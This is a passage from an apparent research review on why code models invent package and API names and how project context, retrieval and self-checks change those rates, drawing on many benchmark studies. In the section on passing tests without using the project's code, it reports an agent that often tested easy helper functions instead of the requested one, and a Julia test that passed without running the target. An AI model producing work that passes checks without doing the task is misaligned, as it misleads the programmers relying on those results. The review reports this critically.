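Information about real packages can reduce fabrication even when the assistant doesn't see the user's project. Spracklen and colleagues had Llama 2 write short statements of which questions each of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages could answer. For every task, they searched these statements and added the five most relevant to the prompt. The share of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama 7B.

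Djire and colleagues tested the same approach in four languages. Retrieval reduced the average rate across all models and languages from 29.7% to 18.1%, more than any other defence. It gave the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. The average improvement was 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust.

In JavaScript, however, retrieval raised the fabrication rates of seven of the eight models. The average increase across all eight was 12.7 percentage points, and Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% without retrieval to 60.9% with it. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm index or the retrieval settings caused the increase.

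Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit in Rust. They retrieved five crates per task from the 10,000 with the most recent downloads and added a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates. The fabrication rate fell by 1.92 points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and 0.96 for OpenCoder, and rose by 0.34 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The study that found a 24.9-point improvement in Rust used a different task. Its models only had to list packages, so they could copy the retrieved names into the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models write code, and the retrieved crates may have had little to do with the references the models got wrong.

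Spracklen and colleagues also tested retrieval by asking for package recommendations, and Djire and colleagues did not include retrieval in their code-writing experiment. The large gains from retrieved lists therefore come from the task on which copying is easiest. These gains support the view that context supplies names, but they do not show how much a retrieved list would help an assistant write a program.

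### Asking the model to check its own packages

Li and Gao tried to reduce fabrication without giving the model any new information. In their method, Chain-of-Confirmation, the model first extracts the packages from the code it has written. It then answers yes or no, without looking anything up, to whether each one exists in the registry. Finally, it rewrites the code using only the packages it has confirmed.

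In a test of this on GPT-4o-mini with 20,721 questions, the rate of invented packages fell from 7.48% to 3.63% (the reported counts for the first figure, 146 of 1,925, give 7.58%). The number of real packages fell by 15%. Simply telling the model to avoid recommending packages reduced the rate only to 5.68% and removed 57% of the real packages.

So the model could reject at least half of the invented names when asked about them directly. Spracklen and colleagues found something similar when they asked four models whether Python packages were valid. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder correctly classified more than 75% of the names from their own output. CodeLlama called most names valid, whether or not the packages existed.

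This ability determines how much a model gains from checking itself. When Spracklen and colleagues had models review and regenerate their answers, DeepSeek Coder's fabrication rate fell from 16.14% to 13.04%, while CodeLlama's fell only from 26.28% to 25.51%. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues reduced rates by 2.22 to 3.26 points this way, and these reductions were small but more reliable than those from retrieval. Among the small models that Djire and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B benefited most. Its Python rate fell from 24.5% to 10.8%, and self-review worked better for it than any other defence in all four languages.

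The internal signals that Ferrando and colleagues found, which responded to unfamiliar names in the prompt, may explain why a model can invent a package and then correctly deny that it exists. The confirmation step puts the invented name in the prompt, where the model may be able to recognize it as unfamiliar. Nobody has tested this explanation on package names.

GPT-4o-mini's bare-prompt fabrication rate of 7.48% reflects more than missing knowledge, because the same model with the same knowledge can get down to 3.63%. If adding project context produces a similar fall, some of it could come from the model answering more carefully rather than from the names in the context.

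### Changing how the model picks its tokens

Djire and colleagues also tried five ways of changing how the model chooses tokens, none of which needs outside information. The simplest, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. It lowered the average fabrication rate from 29.7% to 25.6%, as much as self-review did. It also scored best on whether the recommended packages suited the task, which matters because a model can avoid inventing packages by recommending very few.

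The more elaborate methods were unreliable. DoLa, which compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers to bring out factual knowledge, raised the average rate of invented names to 38.0%. With DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the rate was between 83.5% and 91.2%. Nudging, in which a second model replaces tokens where the first has low confidence, reduced the JavaScript rate for five of the eight models but roughly tripled it for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. These methods change how likely the model is to produce a token, but they contain no list of which packages exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) takes a stricter approach, checking package names during decoding and blocking the invented ones.

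In a final test of whether false names in a prompt carry over to the answer, Djire and colleagues told models to install and use packages that models had previously invented. Mistral 7B's Python fabrication rate rose from 12.4% to 65.6%, though some of that increase came from following the instruction, since the user had asked for the package by name. Retrieval lowered the rate to 41.5%. For Gemma 3 4B, it cut the rate from 77.2% to 11.4%, slightly below that model's rate on ordinary prompts. A list of real packages can evidently outweigh a false instruction, at least for some models.

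### Why these rates do not carry over to private code

All of these studies measure how often models fabricate public names, many of which the models have seen in training. The rate of about 5% is therefore an estimate of h₀ for the easiest kind of name. The rate for a project's own functions could be far higher, and only experiments with project code can measure the difference.

The method of checking has the same limit. Suppose an assistant writes `from orders import void_order` for the online shop. A registry check would look for a package called `orders` on PyPI, but the result would not show whether the shop has a module of that name. The check would ignore `void_order` entirely. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their check can label a reference to a company's private crate as invented because the public registry does not list the crate.

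The remedies for fabricated packages do not work for the shop's functions either. A retrieved list of popular packages does not include those functions. Asking the model to confirm that a name exists works for packages because the model has some memory of which ones exist. It has no such memory of the shop's code, so without context it could only guess again whether `void_order` exists.

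## Experiments that vary how much of the project the model sees

The cleanest experiments on project code change only the project text in the prompt and keep the model and task fixed. Most used models from around 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

### Library calls and project calls at Huawei

Chen and colleagues took 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. In 100 of them the model had to call a third-party library, and in the other 100 the project's own code. They tested CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. Given only the snippet, the models hallucinated an average of 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific calls.

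The same models wrote both kinds of call, so the gap probably comes from what they had seen in training, not from their skill at coding. The larger models did only slightly better than the smaller ones, which is consistent with this explanation because extra parameters can't help a model recall code that was never in its training data.

A model in this position nearly always writes a name, because its whole task is to complete the call, so the share of cases in which it guesses, g, is close to 1. The 85% rate means that at most about 15% of its guesses at project-specific calls were right.

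Chen and colleagues then compared four prompts for the project-specific calls:

- the snippet alone
- the snippet plus similar code that BM25 found in the project
- the snippet plus project files in random order
- the snippet plus a list of valid APIs

Random files worked better than BM25, which is surprising because they were not selected for relevance. One likely reason is that BM25 looks for code resembling the unfinished function, which may not contain the definition the model needs. Whole files contain many definitions, whatever their order. But this approach works only for small projects, because a large one does not fit in the context window.

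Models given the list of valid APIs still hallucinated an average of 44% of calls, even though they could have copied a name from the list.

### How a model invents a name with the right one in view

The case in which CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact()` instead of `willReact()` helps explain this, although it is an imperfect example. The prompt did not include the method's definition, but it did contain the correct name, `willReact`, as a boolean variable.

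The error happened at the first token. The model gave "get" a log-probability of −0.88, or about 41%, against −1.87 (15%) for "is" and −2.45 (9%) for "will". Java programmers usually start the name of a method that reads a value with "get", or with "is" if the value is true or false, so training on Java code favours both over "will". After "get", no continuation could produce `willReact()`, and the model produced the most plausible name starting with "get".

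A correct name in the prompt makes the model more likely to generate that name's tokens, but patterns learned from a vast amount of other code can still make a different token more likely. One wrong token is enough for the model to invent a name. When Chen and colleagues added an outline of the class that lists `willReact()` as a method, the probability of "will" rose to 99% (a log-probability of −0.01). Their software was also blocking invalid names, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the outline alone.

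### Rough values for h₀ and h₁

The Huawei results give rough values for the formula F = c · h₁ + (1 − c) · h₀. The rate with the snippet alone suggests an h₀ of 0.85, and the rate with the list of valid APIs suggests an h₁ of 0.44:

F = 0.44c + 0.85(1 − c)

When the prompt contains 90% of the needed names, the fabrication rate is 48%, and more than four-fifths of the fabrications replace names that the model could have copied from the prompt. For models that use their context this poorly, even perfect retrieval would remove only about half of the fabrications.

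There are several reasons not to take these values too seriously:

- **The measure includes some misuse.** It counts a call as hallucinated if the name is invented, but also if the model passes arguments to a method that takes none, or the reverse. In a larger test by Chen and colleagues, CodeLlama-7B wrote the right name in 29.0% of one set of calls, but 73.3% counted as hallucinated. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 2% of the calls had the right name and still counted.
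- **The snippet alone is not a bare prompt.** Its earlier lines may already call the function the model needs. Some names were therefore probably in view, and h₀ for names that are truly missing could be above 0.85.
- **The sample is small.** It consists of 100 calls from one company's project, completed by four models that are now about three years old.

### Adding snippets or signatures

Two studies from 2024 also added project context, but neither measured how much it reduced fabrication. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 230 Python tasks, 24.56% of the hallucinations they labelled conflicted with the project's context. That total includes 11.26% involving undefined functions, attributes and other dependencies, 12.36% involving data files, configuration and other resources, and 0.94% involving the software environment.

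Zhang and colleagues then tried retrieval. The basic prompt contained only the description and signature of the function to write. The other prompt added the ten snippets from the repository most similar to the task. The researchers measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct tokens two texts share by the number that appear in either.

Retrieval raised Pass@1, the share of generated answers that pass the task's tests, by 0.87 to 3.05 percentage points across the six models. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest, rising from 10.40% to 12.61%, equivalent to about five more tasks out of 230. Fabrication may have fallen by much more, because an answer with an invented function and two ordinary bugs still fails after the function is corrected.

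Signatures led to much larger gains. Nashid, Alian and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual API Completion for Unseen Repositories Using LLMs*, built a tool called LANCE that finds the module a call refers to and adds the signatures of its functions to the prompt. If the line assigns the result to a variable, LANCE lists first the functions whose names are closest to the variable's name. They tested it on 14 small Python and Java applications they had written by hand, so that no model could have learned the code in training.

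The table gives the share of calls in the 272 completion tasks for which the model chose the right function. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version.

| Model and context | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, current file only | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-3.5, with signatures | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4, current file only | 47.4% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4, with signatures | 83.7% | 81.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.8% | 57.1% |

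These figures measure accuracy, and a wrong function may still exist, so the error rates are upper limits on invention. With signatures, GPT-4 invented a function in at most 16.3% of the Java calls, compared with up to 52.6% when it saw only the current file. The 16.3% limit is well below the 44% in the Huawei study, but GPT-4 was a much stronger model than those in that study. The test was also easier, since the project's files averaged about 40 lines and the module was already known.

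Many of the wrong names were plausible. One assistant wrote `is_course_available` where the project has `is_course_active`, and `is_valid_email` where it has `validate_email_address`. LANCE got these right. Some of its errors were calls to real functions that did not suit the task. These are not fabrications, but they are no better for the programmer who has to find the bug.

The comparison with Copilot is less controlled, because Copilot used its own model and chose its own context. The abstract reports that LANCE surpassed Copilot by 143%, but the results show LANCE was 1.43 times as accurate, a 43% improvement. Copilot had access to every file in the project and still chose the wrong function in more than 40% of cases. Access to a repository evidently does not guarantee that the needed signature reaches the model, or that the model uses it.

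### Searching with the invented name

LANCE can look up the right module because the programmer has already typed its name. When nothing in the code points to the right function, the model's own mistake can serve as a clue. Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, observed that an invented call often resembles the real one, so they used it as a search query. In the online shop, their method would work like this:

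1. Before any request, the software indexes the project's functions, classes and attributes. For each function it stores the name, parameters and any description, and computes an embedding vector. One entry is `void_order(order_id, reason)`.
2. The programmer asks for code that cancels an order when a payment fails. The model writes `cancel_order(order_id)`, which does not exist.
3. The software embeds each line the model wrote and looks for the entries with the most similar vectors. `void_order(order_id, reason)` should rank high, since it shares "order" and `order_id` with the invented call, and "void" means nearly the same as "cancel".
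4. The software adds the closest entries, up to 20 of them, as comments above the unfinished code and runs the model again. The model can now copy the name and add the missing argument, as in `void_order(order_id, "payment failed")`.
5. The software can repeat the search with the new code, for a total of three rounds.

Ordinary retrieval would search with the unfinished payment code, which probably resembles card-charging functions more than it resembles `void_order`. The invented call is a better query because it describes the missing function. In the formula, the loop raises c and leaves h₀ unchanged. The loop depends on the model making a guess, because if the model wrote nothing, the software would have no invented call to search with.

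The loop fails if the guess is too far from the real name, or if the model writes no call at all and, for example, changes the order's status directly in the database. Eghbali and Pradel checked 20 completion tasks for each of four models, and each set of 20 required 22 to 25 calls. After three rounds, the prompt had included the right reference for only three to six of these calls per model, one more for each model than with ordinary retrieval.

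The gains in accuracy were correspondingly small. Between 4.8% and 8.3% of calls exactly matched the original code with the initial prompt, and between 5.9% and 13.4% did with the loop. These rates are low partly because Eghbali and Pradel excluded every task the model could already complete exactly and because a match required the right arguments as well as the right name.

They also used the loop to write JavaScript tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, starting it only when a test crashed with an error typical of an invented function. Of 622 follow-up prompts, 26.8% led to a test without hallucinations.

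Chen and colleagues later ran one round of the loop on 416 project-specific calls from 98 recent Java projects on GitHub, and on 109 calls from Huawei's internal projects. Six CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models completed the GitHub calls, and two of Huawei's own models completed the internal ones. The table gives the average share of calls with a hallucination.

| Context | GitHub, first half of a function | GitHub, second half | Huawei |
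|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 69.7% | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| De-Hallucinator, one round | 62.1% | 63.0% | 85.8% |
| Similar snippets | 55.9% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| File outlines, called functions and valid APIs | about 29% | about 24% | not reported |

The loop helped a little on GitHub code and not at all at Huawei, where retrieving similar snippets lowered the rate by about 25 points. Perhaps a company's internal names differ more from public conventions, so the model's guesses would make worse search queries. In the `willReact()` case, CodeLlama-7B first wrote `isReacting()`, and the loop led it to `getReaction()`, a real method that belongs to a different object.

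The last row comes from Chen and colleagues' method, which also blocks invalid names. The row's figures add back the average improvement the researchers attribute to blocking, so they estimate the effect of the context alone. These estimates are much lower than the 44% that remained with a plain list of valid APIs, although the models and code differ.

The outlines of related files seem to account for most of the gain. In the test on calls from the first half of a function, removing the outlines raised the hallucination rate by 186%, while removing the called functions and valid APIs raised it by 82%. An outline shows which class each method belongs to and what it returns, whereas a list gives only names. So context can improve on the 44% figure, even for small models.

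### Experiments from 2026

Recent experiments have also compared no API information with complete information, using new libraries instead of a project's own files. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two Python libraries from 2024 that they had probably not learned, ndonnx for computing with arrays and numba-cuda for programming graphics processors. The models received either no documentation or full specifications of every API the task required. The results below are averages for three models with about seven or eight billion parameters.

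| Measure | ndonnx, no documents | ndonnx, all required documents | numba-cuda, no documents | numba-cuda, all required documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls to APIs that do not exist | 26.27% | 1.58% | 8.28% | 2.38% |
| Library calls that violate the signature | 5.11% | 2.56% | 1.04% | 2.60% |
| Required APIs that the model used | 21.12% | 46.87% | 26.05% | 52.56% |

Here h₁ is about 2%, compared with 44% at Huawei, even though the models are similar in size. Part of the difference is that this measure includes only invented APIs, with misuse recorded separately. The documentation was also much better than a list of names, because each entry described what the function does.

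The prompt also told the models that these were all the APIs the task required. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect this to make models less likely to call anything else. An ordinary assistant cannot give its model such a list, because nobody knows which functions a task needs until someone has solved it, so the 2% is a rate for almost ideal context.

Even with nearly all the fabrications gone, the models used only about half of the required APIs. Failed answers often left out a necessary call or made it incorrectly. Pass@1 on the numba-cuda tasks rose only from 8.13% to 13.10% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29.95% to 39.04% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3. Signature errors in those tasks became more common. In their unit-test benchmark, Le Quang and colleagues also found that context changed the mix of API hallucinations instead of reducing every kind.

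The study's three retrieval methods supplied far less than complete documentation. They found between 19% and 23% of the APIs that the ndonnx tasks required, and between 4% and 10% for numba-cuda. If a system finds 20% of the needed ndonnx names and the measured rates are used for h₀ and h₁, the formula gives a fabrication rate of 21%, down from 26%. The drop is small because the models would still lack 80% of the names they need, even though they almost never invent a name when the needed one is provided.

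In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-Plus. Complete documentation raised Pass@1 by 21 to 33 percentage points on the ndonnx tasks but only 0.5 to 4.3 points on the numba-cuda tasks. The numba-cuda tasks and their starter code contained strong hints about what to write, so the larger models could often rely on general knowledge of GPU programming.

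One of their failures shows more clearly than `willReact()` that a model can invent a function even when it has all the information it needs. The task was to average each element of a series with its neighbours and then take the larger of the average and the original value. The prompt documented every API the task required, none of them an averaging function. The model called `ndx.average`, which ndonnx does not have. NumPy, the best-known Python library for arrays, has an `average` function, so the model may well have carried the name over, much as CodeLlama followed Java's convention of writing "get".

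None of these experiments counts fabrications by the strongest current models. The closest is *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. In each of 145 tasks, the researchers removed a piece of code from a file and had the models rewrite it. They varied the context but kept the task and instructions the same. The paper mainly studies security, but it also reports how often the code passed its functional tests.

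With only the file itself in the prompt, 56.9% of the answers passed. Eleven ways of adding context changed the pass rate by −4.8 to +8.2 points. Searching again with a draft of the answer, as De-Hallucinator does, lowered it by 1.9 points. Filling the prompt with about 118,000 tokens from the repository raised it by 4.0 points. That prompt contained 63% of the definitions that the project's own corrected code refers to, compared with 12% for the file alone.

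These changes are small for such a large increase in visible definitions. Current models may be good at inferring names from the surrounding file, or most of their failures may have causes other than invented names. The pass rate cannot distinguish between these explanations. The projects are also public, and only 19 of the 145 tasks date from 2024 or later, so the models may have learned many of the names in training. Yu and colleagues tested for memorization by rewriting 40 tasks without changing what the code does, and the share of secure answers barely changed. But that test checked the security results, not how often the same models would invent functions in a company's private code.

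## What repository-level benchmarks show

A repository-level benchmark is a set of coding tasks from real software projects. Its makers usually remove a piece of code from a project, give a model some or all of the remaining code, and score what the model writes to replace the missing piece. These benchmarks cover many more projects than the experiments that vary only the context, and some include much stronger models. But few count invented names, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean less fabrication.

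### What the scores measure

RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, two early benchmarks from 2023, test a model on a single line of code by comparing its line with the one the developers wrote. This is a poor way to judge code. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from RepoBench. A correct line that differed only in a variable name scored 85 out of 100 for edit similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match. A wrong line that differed from the original in one number scored 98.

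Invented names can score well too. One version of edit similarity divides the number of characters that have to change by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from one. If the online shop's code contains `void_order(order_id, reason)`, the invented `cancel_order(order_id, reason)` scores 80%. The correct call `void_order(order_id=order_id, reason=reason)` scores only 64% because it includes the parameter names.

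Other benchmarks run tests on the generated code. RepoEval, which came with the retrieval method RepoCoder, includes 373 problems with tests from the projects themselves, according to *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024). However, pass rates don't directly measure fabrication. An assistant may fabricate less and still have the same pass rate, because code with other bugs still fails. Context can also raise the pass rate without changing how often the assistant invents names, for example by showing which date format the project uses.

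### Invented names in five languages

XREPOTEST, from August 2026, is unusual in sorting failures by cause. Le Quang and colleagues asked models to write unit tests for 3,642 functions from open-source projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. A unit test is a short program that calls a function and checks the result. The benchmark runs each set of tests inside the function's project, and the set passes only if every test passes.

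Writing a test requires many project-specific names, because the test has to import the right module, build suitable inputs and read the output. In one Go project, GPT-5.2 had to test a text-search function that returns a `Result`, but the function's code doesn't show the name of the field inside `Result`. The model wrote `res.Occurrences` instead of `res.occurrences`, so the test didn't compile.

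Le Quang and colleagues first tested 14 models with only the function and its class signature in the prompt. The highest pass rate in any language was 26.93%, for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in PHP, and no model exceeded 12.78% in Rust. They then gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B four kinds of extra context, one at a time: ten 50-line snippets chosen by BM25, ten chosen by embedding search, the whole file that contains the function, and information from a language server.

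The whole file usually worked best. It raised Claude's pass rate in Go from 23.65% to 34.14%, compared with 28.05% for BM25, 30.31% for embeddings and 25.35% for the language server. In Julia, the language server's information lowered Claude's rate from 19.88% to 15.64%. This is surprising because signatures helped so much in the LANCE experiments. One possible reason is that the language server looked up functions the target calls, which a test of the target seldom needs to call directly.

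Le Quang and colleagues also report the share of samples that failed because of "API hallucination", both for the function alone and for the whole file. This category includes invented packages and functions, real functions with the wrong arguments, and some outdated calls. The table gives the average for the three models and each model's change in percentage points.

| Language | Function only | With whole file | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
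|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 48.05% | 36.09% | −13.0 | −14.9 | −7.9 |
| Go | 18.89% | 14.35% | −9.9 | −6.8 | +3.1 |
| Ruby | 42.17% | 41.88% | −17.0 | +15.4 | +12.1 |
| Julia | 47.90% | 50.10% | −5.7 | +9.5 | +2.8 |
| PHP | 35.55% | 40.61% | +5.3 | −9.0 | +18.9 |

On average, context appears to help in Rust and Go, make no difference in Ruby, and do harm in Julia and PHP, but the effect also varies by model. In Ruby, a large drop in Claude's fabrication rate cancels out large increases for the other two models. Claude's rate fell in four of the five languages, while GPT-OSS's rose in four. GPT-OSS also had the lowest pass rate of the three models in every language except Ruby.

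### Packages, modules and methods

Le Quang and colleagues also report each type of API hallucination as a share of all hallucinations. Multiplying these shares by the rates above gives the share of all samples, which is easier to interpret. Each cell below lists the figure for the function alone, then the figure with the whole file.

| Language | Invented package or module | Invented function, method or field | Wrong arguments |
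|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 37.4% → 26.3% | 8.1% → 6.9% | 2.2% → 2.5% |
| Go | 4.4% → 0.6% | 13.4% → 12.3% | 1.0% → 1.5% |
| Ruby | 32.4% → 32.5% | 8.1% → 7.7% | 1.3% → 1.2% |
| Julia | 15.7% → 19.4% | 16.5% → 19.6% | 15.7% → 11.0% |
| PHP | 31.6% → 37.5% | 3.6% → 2.7% | 0.3% → 0.0% |

In Go, invented packages almost disappeared, while invented methods and fields barely declined. A Go file lists its imports at the top, so a model that sees the file can copy them, but the types the file uses are often defined elsewhere. Seeing the file therefore raised c, the share of needed names in the context, much more for packages than for methods. The larger drop in invented packages is what we would expect if context mainly supplies names.

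In Go, invented APIs became slightly rarer with context as a share of samples. Le Quang and colleagues write that they "increase markedly" because they rose from 71.2% to 85.9% of all hallucinations, but the total number of hallucinations fell. The suggestion that context may encourage wrong assumptions about packages in Rust also relies on the share of hallucinations. The share of Rust samples with an invented package or module fell by 11 percentage points.

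Some of these "invented" packages and modules may be real. The classifier searches error logs for patterns, and a log often shows only that a name was undefined. If a test for the online shop calls the real `void_order` without importing it, Python reports the same type of error as for the invented `cancel_order`. A PHP test that fails to load the project's classes will also report a real class as not found. This matters most in Rust, Ruby and PHP, where the package category is by far the largest.

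### The apparent increase in PHP and Julia

The classifier gives each sample one label and checks for causes in a fixed order. Rust and Go compilers check for undefined names before a program runs, and for these languages the classifier checks for invented names first. Julia, PHP and Ruby usually detect an undefined name only when they reach the line that uses it. If a file in one of these languages contains a syntax error, nothing runs, and the classifier records a syntax failure no matter how many names the model invented.

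Suppose a model writes a PHP test that lacks a bracket and also calls a nonexistent `cancel_order`. The sample counts only as a syntax error. With the file in the prompt, the model gets the bracket right but still calls `cancel_order`, so the sample now counts as an API hallucination. The recorded hallucination rate rises, although the model invented the same name both times.

With context, syntax failures fell from 17.23% to 12.07% of samples in PHP and from 15.55% to 8.72% in Julia. Without these samples, the API hallucination rate in PHP rises from 43.0% to 46.2%, an increase of about three points instead of five. In Julia, it falls from 56.7% to 54.9% instead of rising.

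But the Julia improvement comes entirely from fewer wrong arguments. Among samples without syntax failures, the share with fabrication in the narrower sense (an invented package, module or function) still rises, from 38.1% to 42.8%.

The correction is also unreliable, because the samples that avoid syntax errors only with context may be unusually difficult. Nobody knows how many of the discarded samples contained fabrications. Depending on whether none or all of them did, the true PHP fabrication rate was between 35.6% and 52.8% without context, and between 40.6% and 52.7% with it. These ranges overlap so much that the averages cannot show whether context increased fabrication in PHP.

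Most of the PHP increase comes from GPT-OSS, whose syntax failures fell from 48.14% to 30.65%. Without GPT-OSS, the average API hallucination rate falls from 35.8% to 33.9%. Changes in syntax errors are less likely to explain Claude's 5.3-point increase, because these errors affected fewer than 2% of its samples in either setting.

The 15-point rise for GPT-5.2 in Ruby can't be due to fewer syntax errors either, since those became more common. Without the file, 25.78% of the test sets passed, but on average they ran only 7.80% of the lines in the target function. Many of these tests probably made little use of the project's code, so there were few opportunities to get its names wrong, which may explain the rise.

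XREPOTEST shows that adding one extra file does not guarantee improvement, even for fairly strong models, but it does not establish that context makes models fabricate more in PHP or Julia.

### Passing tests without using the project's code

Le Quang and colleagues also tested an agent, Claude Code, which could read the whole repository, run its tests and repair them. They compared the agent with the same model answering once, given only the function and class signature, on up to five easy and five hard functions from each project. They don't report API hallucination rates for the agent, but they do report how often its tests called the target function.

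| Language | Test sets that pass, single answer → agent | Test sets that call the target, single answer → agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6% → 98.4% | 100.0% → 98.4% |
| Rust | 38.5% → 72.3% | 93.8% → 95.4% |
| Ruby | 30.0% → 78.6% | 84.3% → 68.6% |
| PHP | 48.3% → 59.8% | 98.9% → 27.6% |
| Julia | 45.5% → 72.7% | 98.2% → 100.0% |

Pass rates were 1.2 to 2.6 times as high with the agent. Go code with an undefined name does not compile, so the Go result implies that at most 1.6% of the agent's final Go test sets contained an invented name. The agent may have invented names earlier and then corrected them.

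In PHP, however, nearly three-quarters of the agent's test sets never called the target function, and the share of the target's lines that ran fell from 50.4% to 17.1%. The agent often tested easier helper functions instead. This is like asking for a test of `void_order` and getting a test of the function that formats order numbers. Such a test contains no invented names, but it's no use to the programmer.

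Even a test that calls the right function name can run the wrong code. In Julia, several versions of a function can share a name, and the type of the input determines which one runs. In one case, the agent had to test a function that goes through a queue in reverse. Its test used an ordinary queue, so Julia ran the forward version, and the test passed without running any of the target function's 13 lines.

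A simpler form of repair avoided this problem. Le Quang and colleagues had GPT-OSS make a first attempt with the whole file in context, then gave it the resulting errors and let it try once more. Its pass rate rose from 25.9% to 52.4% in Go and from 6.3% to 31.6% in PHP. The share of test sets that called the target changed by less than three percentage points in every language.

### Functions that models rewrite instead of calling

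Models also avoid a project's functions when writing ordinary code. Le Hai and colleagues built RepoExec, a benchmark of 355 Python problems, and used it to test 18 models. The prompt contains the functions, classes and variables that the original solution uses, so the model doesn't have to search for them. To measure how many of these it uses, they define the dependency invocation rate:

DIR = |D_g ∩ D_s| / |D_s|

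Here D_s is the set of names supplied in the prompt, and D_g is the set of names in the generated code. If the original solution uses four functions from the project and the model calls three of them, the rate is 75%.

Le Hai and colleagues found that pretrained models, trained only to continue text, generally passed more tests but often rewrote functions they had been given. Models further trained to follow instructions used more of the supplied functions but sometimes wrote needlessly complicated code. Prompts with the full code of each dependency gave better results than prompts with only signatures, with or without descriptions.

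A low fabrication rate does not show that a model is using the project's functions, because the model may rewrite their logic instead of calling them. Suppose it doesn't call `void_order` but changes the order's status directly in the database. It has invented no names, so the measure used here counts this as a success. But the shop no longer records why the order was cancelled, and if a developer later changes `void_order`, the copied logic will be out of date.

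*Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (Le-Anh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of needed definitions that retrieval finds, which is a direct estimate of c. On RepoExec and another Python benchmark, DevEval, BM25 found 54% and 57% of them, and embedding search found 55% and 52%. Both methods did worst on variables, such as constants and settings, finding only 32% to 38%. Le-Anh and colleagues then trained a small model to pick out the needed definitions from the current file and the files it imports, and it found 92% on RepoExec and 89% on DevEval.

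This large improvement in retrieval only slightly improved the generated code. On RepoExec, replacing BM25 with the trained retriever raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's pass rate from 20.79% to 21.97% and its dependency invocation rate from 49.67% to 52.24%. The prompt contained nearly all the definitions the model needed, but the model used only about half of them, much as in the ndonnx and numba-cuda experiments.

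The best results came from adding BM25 snippets to the definitions, since the snippets show how other code uses them. On RepoExec, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given both made far fewer of the errors that invented names cause than it did without context. Assertion failures became more common, which Le-Anh and colleagues attribute to more of the code running far enough to reach the tests' checks. This fits the view that context supplies missing names but leaves other bugs in place.

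One of their examples resembles the `getReact()` case. The model needed to call a file-system object's `exists` method, but the retrieved fragments showed only `isdir` and `listdir`. It wrote `isfile`, which the object doesn't have. `isfile` is often paired with `isdir`, so the partial context may have led the model to the wrong name.

### Rebuilding a file with the project in view

In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) put far more of the project in the prompt. They took 40 self-contained groups of files from 20 popular Python repositories created after January 2025. For each of 366 tasks, they deleted the imports and function bodies from one file and asked a model to rebuild it. The prompt included the function signatures, the other files in the group, the documentation, and the installed packages with their versions. This context averaged 71,000 tokens.

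GPT-5, the best of the eight models when given the full context, passed all the tests for only 37.57% of files and an average of 60.43% of the tests for each file. Across the eight models, scores averaged 9.55 points higher on tests of a file's internal logic than on tests that imitate calls from other files, so fitting code into a project is still harder than writing self-contained logic.

Hong and colleagues do not sort these failures by cause, so many of them may have little to do with invented names. But the failures show that putting the relevant files in the prompt is far from enough to produce correct code.

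Letting models choose what to read, instead of showing them everything, had mixed results. An agent with ordinary command-line tools raised the share of fully correct files from 21.76% to 23.82% for Devstral Small, which has the smallest context window of the three models tested this way. The same setup lowered the share from 33.43% to 31.22% for GPT-5 Mini, which has the largest window. With extra tools that show which other files call the missing code, GPT-5 Mini reached 38.78%, slightly above GPT-5 with the full context.

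The full-context approach also fails when the input is too long for the model. In a version of the benchmark with up to 338,000 tokens of context, 39.13% of Devstral's attempts failed for this reason. The agent avoided most of these failures by reading only part of the project.

### Answers the model already knows

RECUBE uses new repositories because models may have memorized older ones during training, which can make context look less useful than it would be for private code.

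Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memorization in *Beyond Code Snippets*. They built StackRepoQA from 1,318 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and matched the questions to 134 Java projects. They asked two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, 482 of these questions and had both models rate the answers from 1 to 10. Some answers reproduced the accepted ones almost word for word.

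Without retrieval, Claude's average score was 6.59 on questions from before its training cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. A system that searched the project's files and a graph of its structure raised Claude's scores to 7.00 and 5.68. Retrieval therefore recovered only about a fifth of the points Claude lost on the later questions, which it could not have memorized.

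Alebachew and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves performance, but this holds only for Claude. On questions that actually concerned the matched project, Claude's average score rose from 6.54 to 6.95 with retrieval, while GPT-4o's fell from 6.93 to 5.20, and the average over both models fell. These scores measure the quality of written answers, not how often the models invented names. They show that retrieval can make a model's answers worse, and that a model's results on familiar projects may not predict its results on new ones.

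### Code written after the answer

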